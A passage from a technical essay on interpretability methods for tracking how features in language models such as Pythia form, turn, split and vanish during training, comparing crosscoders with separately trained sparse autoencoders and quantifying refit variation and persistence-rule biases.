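Ge and colleagues checked their interpretation of the decoder norm with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect one property from a model's activations. For each feature in a 6,144-feature crosscoder, they trained a probe at every checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the feature was active. If the model did not yet represent the pattern, the probe's loss should be high. The correlation between a feature's decoder norm and its probe's loss averaged −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153 across features.

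This strong correlation is good evidence that a feature's norm usually tracks how easily the pattern can be read from the model. It is weaker evidence that the pattern is absent when the norm is near zero, because the correlation could be strong even if the pattern were still partly readable at that point. The check also can't show that each feature stands for a single concept, because the crosscoder supplied the labels for the probes.

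A simplified case shows how a concept can be present while its norm is zero. Suppose a concept really contributes a length *s* to the activations at some checkpoint, the crosscoder gives it a contribution *c*, and the penalty is proportional to *c*. Training then minimises

(*s* − *c*)² + λ*c*

The minimum is at *c* = *s* − λ/2, or at zero if *s* is less than λ/2. If λ is 1, a contribution of 5 shrinks to 4.5, and one of 0.4 becomes 0. A concept that forms gradually would therefore seem to form later than it did.

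*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examined crosscoders that compare a base model with its chat version. With a penalty proportional to feature strength, many features that seemed to exist only in the chat model were artefacts. In some cases, the penalty had forced a useful feature's norm to zero in the base model. In others, the crosscoder had probably split a concept shared by both models across two indices. A crosscoder with the BatchTopK rule, which limits how many features are active instead of penalising their strength, largely avoided both problems.

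Ge and colleagues use a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off for large contributions and so shrinks them much less. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so the contribution of 0.4 in the example would still disappear. Their crosscoder's rule for deciding when a feature is active leaves even truly inactive features with a small positive norm, so they count only checkpoints where the norm is above 0.3 when calculating how long features last. With a higher cutoff, a feature that forms gradually would be assigned a later birth.

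A feature's norm can be compared across checkpoints but not directly with another feature's norm, because doubling a feature's strengths and halving its norm at every checkpoint changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. A common cutoff therefore makes sense only after rescaling each feature's norms to the same maximum.

### The turn near step 1,000

A crosscoder can follow a feature whose direction changes because it learns a separate direction for each feature at each checkpoint. In the 98,304-feature crosscoder for Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found that most features turned sharply around step 1,000, leaving their new directions nearly perpendicular to the old ones. The features turned more slowly after that, and their final directions still resembled those from soon after step 1,000.

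During this rotation, a tracker that matched features by cosine similarity would record that almost every feature died and a new one replaced it, while a crosscoder would keep each feature's index and record its new direction.

The finding doesn't show that thousands of existing concepts moved at once. The average covers features that emerged during training, most of which began to form around step 1,000. Before then, many of them had norms close to zero, so they contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction and their directions had little meaning. A feature that already had a substantial norm and kept activating on the same text while its direction turned would be better evidence that a concept moved.

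SAE-Track also found large changes, although it handles the directions differently. Xu and colleagues compared each feature's direction during training with its final direction. The similarity was low early in training, then rose rapidly and levelled off. Some directions kept changing after the features' meanings had settled. Stecher and colleagues found a similar pattern in separately trained SAEs, where activation profiles settled long before directions did.

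### Measuring whether the model uses a feature

A large decoder norm indicates that a pattern is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured each feature's effect on the model's answers. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They chose checkpoints around jumps in the models' accuracy at subject–verb agreement, or around shifts in their activations. One Pythia triplet consisted of the checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens.

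The test items have one right and one wrong continuation, such as "is" and "are" after "The farmer". The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the change in

log *p*(wrong) − log *p*(right)

when one sets the feature's strength to zero. A positive effect means that the feature was helping the model to answer correctly. Running this experiment for every feature would be slow, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. They then compared two checkpoints with a ratio they call the Relative Indirect Effect:

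RelIE = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

A value of 0 means that only the first checkpoint uses the feature for the task, 1 means that only the second does, and 0.5 means that the effects are equally large. With three checkpoints, each gets a share of the total effect. A Pythia feature for compound nouns in scientific writing had shares of 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle checkpoint used it. Another, for the word part "man", had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. This looks like a resurgence, in network tracking terms, of the feature's use. The feature itself may have been present at the middle checkpoint without affecting these answers.

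To test RelIE, Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most important features for each task one at a time and compared the damage at two checkpoints. In one Pythia task, with checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, the ratio of damage had a rank correlation of 0.93 with RelIE but only 0.32 with the relative size of the decoder norms. RelIE did better in most comparisons, though the norms were slightly ahead in one OLMo comparison, at 0.95 against 0.90. RelIE's high scores are partly expected, since it estimates the same effects that the removals measure directly. The low score for the norms is more informative, because it shows that a feature's presence can be a poor guide to how much the model uses it.

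The ratio uses absolute values, so it hides changes of sign. A feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another scores 0.5, the same as one that helps equally at both. The ratio also requires a task with known right and wrong answers. Grammar provides thousands of examples with known answers, but someone tracking a model's concept of being tested would first have to decide which answers should depend on that concept.

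### Dictionaries over the output weights

In October 2026, *Learning to Read Out* applied the crosscoder to a model's weights instead of its activations. A language model's final matrix, called the unembedding matrix or readout, has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores a possible next token by multiplying that token's row by the final activation. The crosscoder takes each token's row at 32 checkpoints as input, where Ge and colleagues used the activations for a piece of text. Each token has one set of feature strengths shared across all checkpoints, and each checkpoint has its own decoder directions.

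A feature here is a direction that a group of vocabulary tokens have in common. The dictionary covers every token in the vocabulary and needs no text, so it doesn't depend on a reference sample. However, it describes only the output step, so it could omit a concept that the model uses in its middle layers without raising the scores of a recognisable group of words.

The researchers compared one such crosscoder for Pythia-160M with 32 SAEs trained on separate checkpoints, all with 8,192 features. The crosscoder's explained variance was within 0.1 of the separate SAEs' at every checkpoint, and it used far fewer features per row, 1.9–3.5% of the total against 11–14% for the SAEs. It had about 403 million parameters, as many as the 32 SAEs combined. Despite the similar explained variance, replacing the final readout with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 3.76,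 because the scale of the scores was wrong. Larger crosscoders for larger models raised the loss much less, by 0.23 for Pythia-1B and 0.35 for Pythia-6.9B.

These dictionaries also show a major change near step 1,000. The researchers combined six measures, including changes in decoder norms and directions, and found that they peaked together between steps 512 and about 1,600 in all three Pythia models. The same period emerged from 20 of the 21 Pythia dictionaries they fitted. In measurements of the raw weights, the largest movement came slightly earlier, between steps 128 and 512.

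The histories of individual features were much less stable. In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24% of features were strong early and then decayed. In a dictionary fitted to the same model only from step 256 on, 0.02% did. The missing early steps can't explain the difference, because 25% of the main dictionary's features still counted as decaying when the researchers ignored everything before step 256. Changing the sparsity penalty also changed the results. In Pythia-160M dictionaries with 8,192 features, the share that persisted throughout training ranged from under 1% at the lowest penalty to 83% at the highest. Dictionaries that differed only in their random seed agreed to within about one percentage point, so repeating the fit with new seeds would not have revealed the problem.

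### When the index and the concept come apart

A feature can keep the same index while its meaning changes, so a record based on the index alone would miss the change. Xu and colleagues found an SAE-Track feature that at first responded to the word "firm" in any sense, including "hold firm" and "law firm". By the end of training, the examples that activated it most strongly were all about companies. They also describe larger shifts, in which an index moves from one word to another or from a word to a broader concept. They offer SAE-Track as a tool for study and don't expect it to track every feature strictly. In one replication of GPT-2 small, nearly all activations briefly pointed in the same direction early in training, which disrupted the tracking at that point.

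SAE-Track produces a separate activation profile at each checkpoint, so a researcher can catch such changes by correlating the profiles of the same index across checkpoints and ending the lineage when the correlation falls too low. This check again requires a match threshold, which is difficult to choose.

In a crosscoder, the meaning of an index can't drift as freely because all checkpoints share its activation strength on each text. Suppose an index stood for exams early in training and for French later. It would be active on both kinds of text at every checkpoint, and the later decoder would add a French direction to passages about exams. Ge and colleagues argue that the resulting error discourages such mixtures, and report that their features were consistent enough to interpret. The pressure is weaker when the two meanings overlap. If only a tenth of the text that activates a feature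 changes, one index that roughly fits both versions may give a lower loss than two that fit exactly.

Decoder norms may not reveal such compromises. *fmxcoders* (2026), a study of crosscoders trained across layers, describes a fault in the standard design that norm-based checks do not detect. Tying the layers' weights together and randomly hiding some layers during training roughly doubled the features' average functional coherence. It is not known whether crosscoders trained across checkpoints have the same fault.

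In the opposite failure, a concept persists but moves to another index. In the largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to long passages of repeated text. Each was present for one continuous period, then vanished abruptly. A search for similar directions in dictionaries of different sizes found three such features in the smallest and eight in the largest. After step 2,000, almost every checkpoint had exactly one of them. In the largest dictionary, a tracker that relied on the index would have recorded a series of deaths and births for one continuing concept. Ge and colleagues consider such cases rare and found them mainly among features that are active very often. They suggest that the text activating the features changed slightly with each switch, so some switches may reflect real refinements. Detecting these switches still requires comparing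 features with different indices, the matching step that crosscoders were meant to avoid.

### A split that the norms hide

The common strength can also hide a split. Suppose that at an early checkpoint, every passage about tests produces the activation (5, 0, 0). Later the model distinguishes two kinds, and school exams produce (3, 4, 0) while software tests produce (3, 0, 4). A crosscoder could describe this history in three ways:

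- **One index for all tests.** Its best later direction lies halfway between the two kinds, which leaves a squared error of 8 on every passage and hides the split.
- **Three indices.** A general feature exists only at the early checkpoint, and two narrow ones exist only at the later checkpoint. This is the true history, and the error is zero.
- **Two indices.** One is active on exams and the other on software tests, and at the early checkpoint both have the direction (1, 0, 0). The error is again zero.

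If the penalty is proportional to the size of the contributions, the second and third descriptions have the same loss, but the third uses one fewer index, so training will tend to favour it when the dictionary's size is limited. Both narrow features would then have a norm of 1 at both checkpoints, wrongly suggesting that the model already distinguished exams from software tests at the earlier one. This can happen because the encoder can use activations from the later checkpoint to tell the passages apart.

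If a feature for tests of AI systems split from a general feature for tests, its norm could date it to when the general one formed, perhaps long before the model distinguished tests of AI systems from other tests. The decoder directions would reveal the split. In the example, the cosine between the two narrow features falls from 1 at the early checkpoint to 0.36 at the later one. In a merge, the two directions would move together. A linear probe offers another check, since a probe on the early activations could not tell exams from software tests. The strong average correlation that Ge and colleagues found suggests that such mismatches are not typical, but they measured it on their smallest dictionary, which has the least room for narrow features.

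SAE-Track can't use information from later checkpoints in this way. After a split, one of the narrow features would probably keep the general feature's index. The other would have to take an index that had been inactive or had meant something else, and nothing in the record would link it to the general feature. The table compares how the two methods would probably record each kind of change.

| Change in the model | SAE-Track | Crosscoder |
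|---|---|---|
| A concept forms | An index changes from noise or another meaning | A norm rises from near zero |
| A concept's direction turns | The index usually survives if the turn is gradual | The index can survive even an abrupt turn |
| A concept's active text changes | The activation profile of the index changes | One index replaces another, or one index covers both versions |
| A concept splits | One part keeps the index, and the other takes over an unrelated one | Norms may stay constant while two directions move apart |

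SAE-Track can run while the model is still training, because each new checkpoint needs only a short period of further training from the previous dictionary. The usual crosscoder has to be fitted again to include a new checkpoint, and the Pythia-1B comparison in *Learning to Read Out* suggests that changing the set of checkpoints can change the histories already recorded for features. Even with SAE-Track, Xu and colleagues cannot tell when a feature formed until training ends, because they count it as formed only from the point at which it acquires a meaning that lasts until the final checkpoint.

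## Separating change in the model from change in the measurement

A tracker that compares separately trained dictionaries can record births and deaths in a model that has not changed. SAEs start training from random weights, and different starting weights can produce different dictionaries from the same activations. This refit variation will produce some events in any comparison of two checkpoints, and researchers need to know how many before treating a birth as evidence that a concept formed.

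### Tests of stability

The most direct test is to train a second dictionary on the same checkpoint with a different seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. If a feature from the first dictionary is missing from the second, its absence from another checkpoint's dictionary is weak evidence that the model changed.

A researcher can also vary the dictionary's width (its number of features) and its training budget (the amount of text used to train it). A feature that appears at only one setting depends partly on these choices. Differences in these settings between checkpoints can create false events, for example when later dictionaries are trained on more text.

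Redrawing the reference sample tests whether an event depends on a few tokens. If a feature is active on exactly 0.5% of all tokens, its count will typically vary by about 10 between samples of 20,000 tokens, and it will fall below the minimum of 100 set by Stecher and colleagues about half the time. Features also tend to be active several times in the same document, which makes the count vary more, so it is better to redraw whole documents than single tokens.

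The remaining test is persistence, which requires a feature's lineage to continue through several checkpoints. Unlike in the other tests, the model keeps training between checkpoints, so a lineage can end either because the model dropped the concept or because one dictionary missed it.

### How much two dictionaries of one checkpoint differ

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random seed differed. They matched the features one-to-one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on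 Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%.

Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries of the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, so a clear description does not guarantee that a feature will reappear. For example, one feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic description of it scored 0.87 out of 1 for accuracy. The feature paired with it in another dictionary was active on fragments of words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10.

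Later studies found more agreement, partly because they used smaller dictionaries and compared only decoder directions. Gerasimov and colleagues measured each feature's reappearance probability, the share of other dictionaries that contain a match for it. Across 96 dictionaries of one GPT-2 layer, the average was about 0.75. Many features reappeared in nearly every dictionary, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

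| Source | Model | Features in dictionary | Requirement | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same partner by encoder and decoder in one other dictionary | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | As above | 30% |
| *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* | Pythia-160M | 12,288 | Decoder match in both of two other dictionaries | 67% |
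| *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* | Pythia-410M | 16,384 | As above | 56% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 16,384 | Decoder match in at least 95% of other dictionaries | 51% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 65,536 | As above | 32% |

Dictionary width doesn't always have the same effect. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of features meeting their requirement in layer 4 of Pythia-160M rose from 42% to 63% when they made the dictionary four times as large.

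The SAE training budget can matter even more. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* compares dictionaries of Pythia-70M at different budgets, leaving out features that reappeared in only one of the two other dictionaries. Among the rest, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens of SAE training and 76% after 1 billion. Stecher and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on at most about 256,000 tokens, less than 1% of the smaller budget. They matched features by activation profile and ignored rare ones, so the 15% figure doesn't apply directly to their results, but their features could still vary a lot between refits. Even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features in the GPT-2 experiment reappeared in almost no other dictionary.

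Most of these studies fed every dictionary text in the same order, which probably makes the dictionaries easier to match. Li included a pair of SAE runs with the same starting weights but different text orders, and tested how well one run's predicted effects between features carried over to another run. Restricting each run to its own active features lowered the score by 0.34 for this pair and by 0.38 for runs with different seeds, so fixing the seed is not enough to make two dictionaries comparable.

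Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs can be made consistent. They matched features one-to-one between dictionaries from TopK SAEs trained on a language model, and the pairs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.80. But many of the matches could still be poor. The average would also be 0.80 if 70% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the other 30% had 0.45.

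*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports that about 70% of the decoder directions in dictionaries with 4,096 features had a match in each of five larger dictionaries. Between dictionaries of equal size trained on different collections of text, only 26% to 59% of the directions matched. Both results come from embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one list of numbers, so the shares may differ for token activations. The results still suggest training the dictionaries for all checkpoints on the same text.

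### Which features fail to reappear

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, those that seldom reappear, matter less to the model's predictions. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and removing four times as many of them still did much less damage. Automatic descriptions of unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, and 39% included the term "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

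Some of the instability arises because different dictionaries represent the same region of activation space with different directions. The unstable features of one dictionary, taken together, spanned much the same region as those of another. To see how this could happen, the researchers generated artificial data from 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in a single plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every dictionary, but those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time. If a tracker finds a new direction inside an old region, the model may not have learned anything new.

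A tracker still can't safely ignore unstable features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that frequent features with clear meanings tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary substantially. A feature that represents tests of AI systems could easily be one that a single dictionary misses.

### Measuring the baseline for births

A researcher can estimate refit variation by training two dictionaries on one checkpoint and treating them as if they came from different checkpoints:

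1. Train two dictionaries on the new checkpoint, with different seeds but otherwise the same settings as the dictionary for the previous checkpoint.
2. Match the first new dictionary to the second, using the tracker's usual similarity measure, pairing rule and threshold. Let *q* be the share of its features that find a match.
3. Match the first new dictionary to the previous checkpoint's dictionary in the same way, and let *m* be the share that find a match.
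4. Compare the apparent birth rate, 1 − *m*, with the refit variation, 1 − *q*.

If the model has not changed, *m* should be about equal to *q*. Suppose *q* is 0.70 and *m* is 0.56. The tracker records 44% of the features as births, but 30% would have lacked a match even if the model had not changed. If old and new features are equally likely to reappear in a refit, *m* is *q* times the share of features that already existed. That share is therefore 0.56/0.70, or 80%, and the other 20% are new. If new features are less likely to reappear than old ones, this calculation underestimates births.

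The correction gives an overall rate but doesn't show which births are real. For that, the researcher can train two dictionaries on each checkpoint and count a feature as born only if it appears in both new dictionaries and neither old one. Suppose the model hasn't changed and a certain feature has a probability *p* of appearing in any given dictionary. Once it has appeared in one new dictionary, the chance of a false birth is

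*p*(1 − *p*)²

if the dictionaries are independent. With only one dictionary per checkpoint, the chance is 1 − *p*. For a feature with *p* at 0.95, the stricter rule reduces it from 5% to 0.2%, and for one with *p* at 0.05, from 95% to 4.5%. The worst case is a *p* of one third, where the chance is still about 15%. Every further dictionary of the old checkpoint multiplies the risk by another 1 − *p*.

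Refit variation changes as the model learns, so it has to be measured at every checkpoint. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Stecher and colleagues counted 3,327 active features in the untrained Pythia-160M and 2,408 in the fully trained model. An active feature in an early dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything.

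Dividing births by training steps can create a false trend. Suppose every comparison produces 900 false births. The checkpoints used by Stecher and colleagues are 1,000 steps apart at the start and 40,000 steps apart in the fourth interval, so the rate would fall 40-fold, from 0.9 births per step to 0.0225, even if the model never changed. Reporting births per comparison, alongside the refit baseline, avoids the problem.

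It might take less compute to predict which features are stable from a single dictionary. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a classifier that does this using six simple statistics. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it ranks the stable one higher 87% of the time. The most useful statistic was how similar a feature's direction was to those of its ten nearest neighbours, and features with more similar neighbours were more likely to reappear. But a classifier fitted to SAEs trained on 50 million tokens scored only 70% on SAEs trained on 1 billion, so it might transfer just as poorly between checkpoints of a model.

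### The four-of-six rule

Stecher and colleagues rely mainly on persistence. They call a feature a persistent carrier if its lineage is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the untrained model, at steps 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. These are the long-lived features whose activation profiles settled before their directions. There were 51 in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. The researchers also tried stricter versions of the rule on the smaller model:

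| Checkpoints required | Features that qualify | Born by step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 | 51 | 73% |
| At least 5 | 43 | 86% |
| All 6 | 37 | 100% |

They conclude that the early formation of these features is not an artefact of the threshold, since stricter rules make the pattern stronger. However, the same 37 early features are the numerator in all three percentages (37 of 51, 37 of 43 and 37 of 37). A lineage is an unbroken chain, so a feature has to exist by step 1,000 to be stable at all six checkpoints and by step 10,000 to be stable at five. Tightening the rule removed only features born later, and the 100% in the last row is true by definition. Even the loosest rule excludes features born after step 40,000, because too few checkpoints remain.

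The rule also favours features that SAEs find easily. Suppose the model keeps a feature throughout training, and each dictionary has a 70% chance of finding it. If the dictionary at step 1,000 finds it, the chance that the next five all do too is 0.7⁵, or 17%. With a 95% chance per dictionary, it is 77%. The 51 long-lived features are only about 2% of those active at the end of training, and refit variation could explain part of this low share, since it may keep features off the list that were in the model all along.

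To test robustness, Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis from three more random initialisations for Pythia-160M and two more for Pythia-410M, and also tried a larger SAE training budget. The number of long-lived features varied by at most 12% across seeds. In every run, at least 70% of them had formed early and were active on a broad range of tokens. The size of the group is therefore reproducible, but the researchers don't report whether the same features reappeared, so two runs could each produce about 50 long-lived features with none in common.

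### What it costs to remove long-lived features

If long-lived features matter to the model, removing them should harm its predictions. Stecher and colleagues removed groups of features from all four studied layers at once and measured how much the prediction loss rose beyond the increase caused by using SAE reconstructions. They compared the long-lived features with two groups of about the same size. The "roots" were equally high in the containment hierarchy, with at least ten other features nested under them, but had been stable at fewer than four checkpoints. The "leaves" had no features nested under them and were matched to the long-lived features by layer and by how often they were active.

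| Features removed | Pythia-160M: rise in loss (95% interval) | Pythia-410M: rise in loss (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived features | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Matched leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The larger model provides the clearest support for persistence, since removing its long-lived features harmed performance more than three times as much as removing the roots. The difference in the smaller model is in the same direction, but the intervals overlap considerably.

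Stecher and colleagues describe the gap between the long-lived features and the leaves in Pythia-160M as about 91-fold, but that ratio means little because removing the leaves had an effect that can't be distinguished from zero. In Pythia-410M, the ratio was only about two. Removing the leaves there also did more damage than removing the roots, with no overlap between the intervals. If importance came from a high position in the hierarchy, removing the roots should have done more damage.

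The result for Pythia-160M also depends on features that are hard to interpret. The researchers divided the 51 long-lived features by how confidently a language model could describe them. Removing the 32 it described more confidently, such as features for sentence openers and word endings, raised the loss by 0.001. Removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91, though the interval was very wide (0.06 to 2.55). These 19 include features for character-encoding errors, fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, and separators near HTML code.

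Stecher and colleagues argue that their overall account holds without these byte-level features, since the readable features are also persistent and have many others nested under them. But almost nothing of the ablation result remains when the byte-level features are excluded. A persistence rule can find features the model depends on, but in this model those features mostly handled text and did not represent concepts a person would want to track.

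### The collapse in layer 11

The hardest case in the study is layer 11 of Pythia-160M, the model's last layer. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, its number of active features fell from 612 to 39. A tracker would record at least 573 deaths, about 70% of the net decline in active features across all four layers. Meanwhile, the model's overall prediction loss kept falling, which is an improvement.

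Measurements of the activations themselves, which don't involve an SAE, show that the layer really did change. One of these is the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the activations spread across:

effective rank = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the variance along the *i*-th principal direction. If the variance is spread evenly over 13 directions, the effective rank is 13.

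| Step | Active features | Average length of activations | Largest single value | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 578 | 93.9 | 138 | 85 |
| 80,000 | 612 | 62.0 | 108 | 84 |
| 120,000 | 39 | 98.8 | 15.3 | 28 |
| 143,000 | 37 | 108.0 | 15.0 | 13 |

Activations in one layer grew longer after training step 80,000, while those in the other three layers continued to shrink. The extremely large values previously seen in a few neurons disappeared. Most of the remaining variance lay in directions closely tied to the model's output step.

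The SAE could not represent the new arrangement. Almost the same 37 features were active on every token, so they no longer distinguished one piece of text from another. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model more than replacing them with their average. The disappearance of features from the dictionary is little evidence that the model had stopped representing the concepts. SAE training concentrates on directions with high variance, but a concept can remain readable in a direction with little variance. The model also kept improving, which would be surprising if it had just lost hundreds of useful concepts.

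Low effective rank can't fully explain the failure in the smaller model, because layer 11 of Pythia-410M reached an effective rank of 6 and its SAE still worked well. Stecher and colleagues attribute the failure to the combination of low rank, vanishing outliers and alignment with the output step. They rule out undertraining because an SAE trained on ten times as many tokens had 38 active features instead of 37. But that was still only 1.28 million tokens, far below the 10 million to 10 billion in the seed studies, so a properly trained SAE might still recover more features.

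Training another small dictionary would have seemed to confirm the deaths, because the failure was reproducible. Repeating the run with different seeds can rule out chance results, but not a tool that fails the same way every time. Tracking should therefore also include checks of how well each dictionary reconstructs its checkpoint's activations, and of whether the raw activations change suddenly. Linear probes trained before and after the collapse could show whether particular concepts were still readable. Until someone runs such probes, the accurate conclusion is that tracking failed in this layer after step 80,000. Medical researchers similarly record when they lost contact with patients who leave a study, instead of counting them as dead.

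### What persistence rules cost

Requiring features to persist delays every finding. Under the four-of-six rule, a feature born by step 1,000 qualifies at step 80,000 at the earliest, about 166 billion tokens later. One first seen at step 40,000 qualifies only at the end of training. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, four in a row would take only 3,000 steps, or about 6 billion tokens. But surviving 3,000 steps is much weaker evidence that a feature will last, and the researcher would have to train many more dictionaries.

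The rule also discards features that the model uses only briefly. For example, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut studied three Pythia checkpoints and found a feature for compound nouns that affected the model's answers only at the middle one. A temporary feature could be important if it helped another one to form, or if the model behaved badly while it was present.

Narrow features are especially likely to be lost. Stecher and colleagues ranked the features active at step 1,000 of Pythia-160M by how broadly they were active. 43% of the broadest quarter survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest. A feature that represents tests of AI systems would probably be narrow, so a strict persistence rule could remove the feature a safety researcher was looking for.

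Training several dictionaries on the same checkpoint, each with a different random seed, requires more computation but avoids both the delay and the bias against short-lived features. If a birth repeats across seeds, researchers could report it immediately as provisional, then use later checkpoints to see whether the feature lasts.

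## When features are born in pretraining

Researchers use the word "birth" for several different events, so even a feature that reappears in every refit has no single birth date. Published studies place most births anywhere from the first 1,000 steps of pretraining to step 40,000 or later. Much of this spread arises because the studies date different events and space their checkpoints differently.

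### Four meanings of birth

A researcher who reports that a feature was born may mean any of these:

- Detection: the dictionary of some checkpoint contains a feature that matches the later one.
- Strength: the feature's decoder norm, or the share of text on which it is active, rises above a chosen threshold.
- Meaning: the passages that activate the feature most strongly have something recognisable in common.
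- Effect: removing the feature changes what the model predicts.

These dates can be far apart, as a hypothetical example shows. A researcher uses both separate SAEs and a crosscoder to track a feature that, by the end of training, is active on plural subjects, such as "keys" in "the keys are". The researcher also measures how much removing the feature lowers the log-odds of the correct verb.

| Step | Match in the checkpoint's SAE | Decoder norm, as a share of its maximum | Top 20 passages with a plural subject | Effect of removal |
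|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | no | 0.02 | 3 | 0.00 |
| 512 | yes | 0.15 | 6 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | yes | 0.45 | 9 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 | yes | 0.80 | 18 | 0.02 |
| 4,000 | yes | 1.00 | 19 | 0.60 |

The feature was born at step 512 if we date it by detection, and at step 1,000 if we use a norm cutoff of 0.3. The date is step 2,000 if at least 15 of the top 20 passages must fit the description, and step 4,000 if the effect must reach 0.1. The earliest and latest dates are about 7 billion tokens apart at Pythia's batch size.

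The effect can also come before the detection if one dictionary happens to miss a feature that the model already uses.

### Information the model cannot yet express

Two such dates differ for subject number (whether a subject is singular or plural). *Learning to Read Out* reports that at step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe could read subject number from the final activations almost perfectly, but the model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance. Even the best output matrix from the other intermediate checkpoints did no better than chance when applied to the same activations.

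A probe can detect a distinction that the model can't yet express, because the model's preference between two words depends only on the dot product of the activation and the difference between the words' output rows. If the activation is (1, 0) after a plural subject and (−1, 0) after a singular one, a probe can separate the two cases perfectly. But if the difference between the rows for "are" and "is" is (0, 1), the model's preference is zero in both cases. The model can express the distinction only after training changes the activations or the rows so that they are no longer perpendicular.

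The learning rate of the output matrix can change when a concept first affects a model's output. In one experiment, researchers trained 31-million-parameter models from the same starting weights and varied only this rate. They compared how well a probe and the model's own output identified the frequency class of the next token. The gap between the two closed by step 1,024 at the standard rate and by step 2,048 at a quarter of that rate, although the models' final losses were nearly equal. Each setting had only one run, but the result suggests that a date based on the model's output partly reflects how fast the output matrix learns. A developer who wants the earliest sign of a concept would do better to look at activations.

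### The wave near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues dated each feature's birth by its decoder norm and found two main groups of features in Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features were present in the untrained model, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and peaked at various later times. A few appeared only late in training.

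Most features that formed also lasted, with norms above the cutoff at more than 60% of checkpoints. This percentage can understate how much of training a feature was present for, because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 10,000. A feature that forms at step 1,000 and survives to the end is present at only 21 checkpoints, or 66%, but for more than 99% of training.

The model's prediction loss falls quickly before step 1,000, so it must be learning something before most features form. Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of neighbouring tokens in a sample of 10 million tokens. The predictions came close to these frequencies early on, and the loss approached what a model could achieve from the frequencies alone. The researchers infer that the model first learns simple statistics and then starts to form features.

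Measurements without a feature dictionary point to the same period. *Learning to Read Out* tested whether the output rows of Pythia-160M separated 35 broad categories of words, such as nouns for animals. Probes could tell all 35 apart from other words by step 1,000, and 33 of them had their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. Word frequency, word length and similar properties didn't explain the result.

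The step number may be specific to Pythia, whose developers raised the learning rate gradually until step 1,430. Halving this warm-up period in a 31-million-parameter model did not change when its output features peaked, so the warm-up is probably not the whole explanation. In OLMo 2 7B, the output matrix changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000 (1–3% of its main training phase), though this peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance (*p* = 0.12).

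Stecher and colleagues report that births per step fell about 40-fold in the first 1% of training. With no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, their data can only compare that whole interval with later ones. Their published counts weight each birth by the number of tokens on which the new feature is active:

| Model | Births, steps 0 to 1,000 | Births, steps 1,000 to 10,000 | Fall in the count | Fall per step |
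|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1,288,000 | 154,000 | 8-fold | 75-fold |
| Pythia-410M | 1,414,000 | 287,000 | 5-fold | 44-fold |

The second interval is nine times as long as the first, which alone could produce a ninefold fall in births per step. The remaining fall is still large, although variation between refits probably adds false births to the comparison with the untrained model. These data support an early burst of births, but they don't establish its size or when in the first 1,000 steps it happened.

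### Features that exist before training

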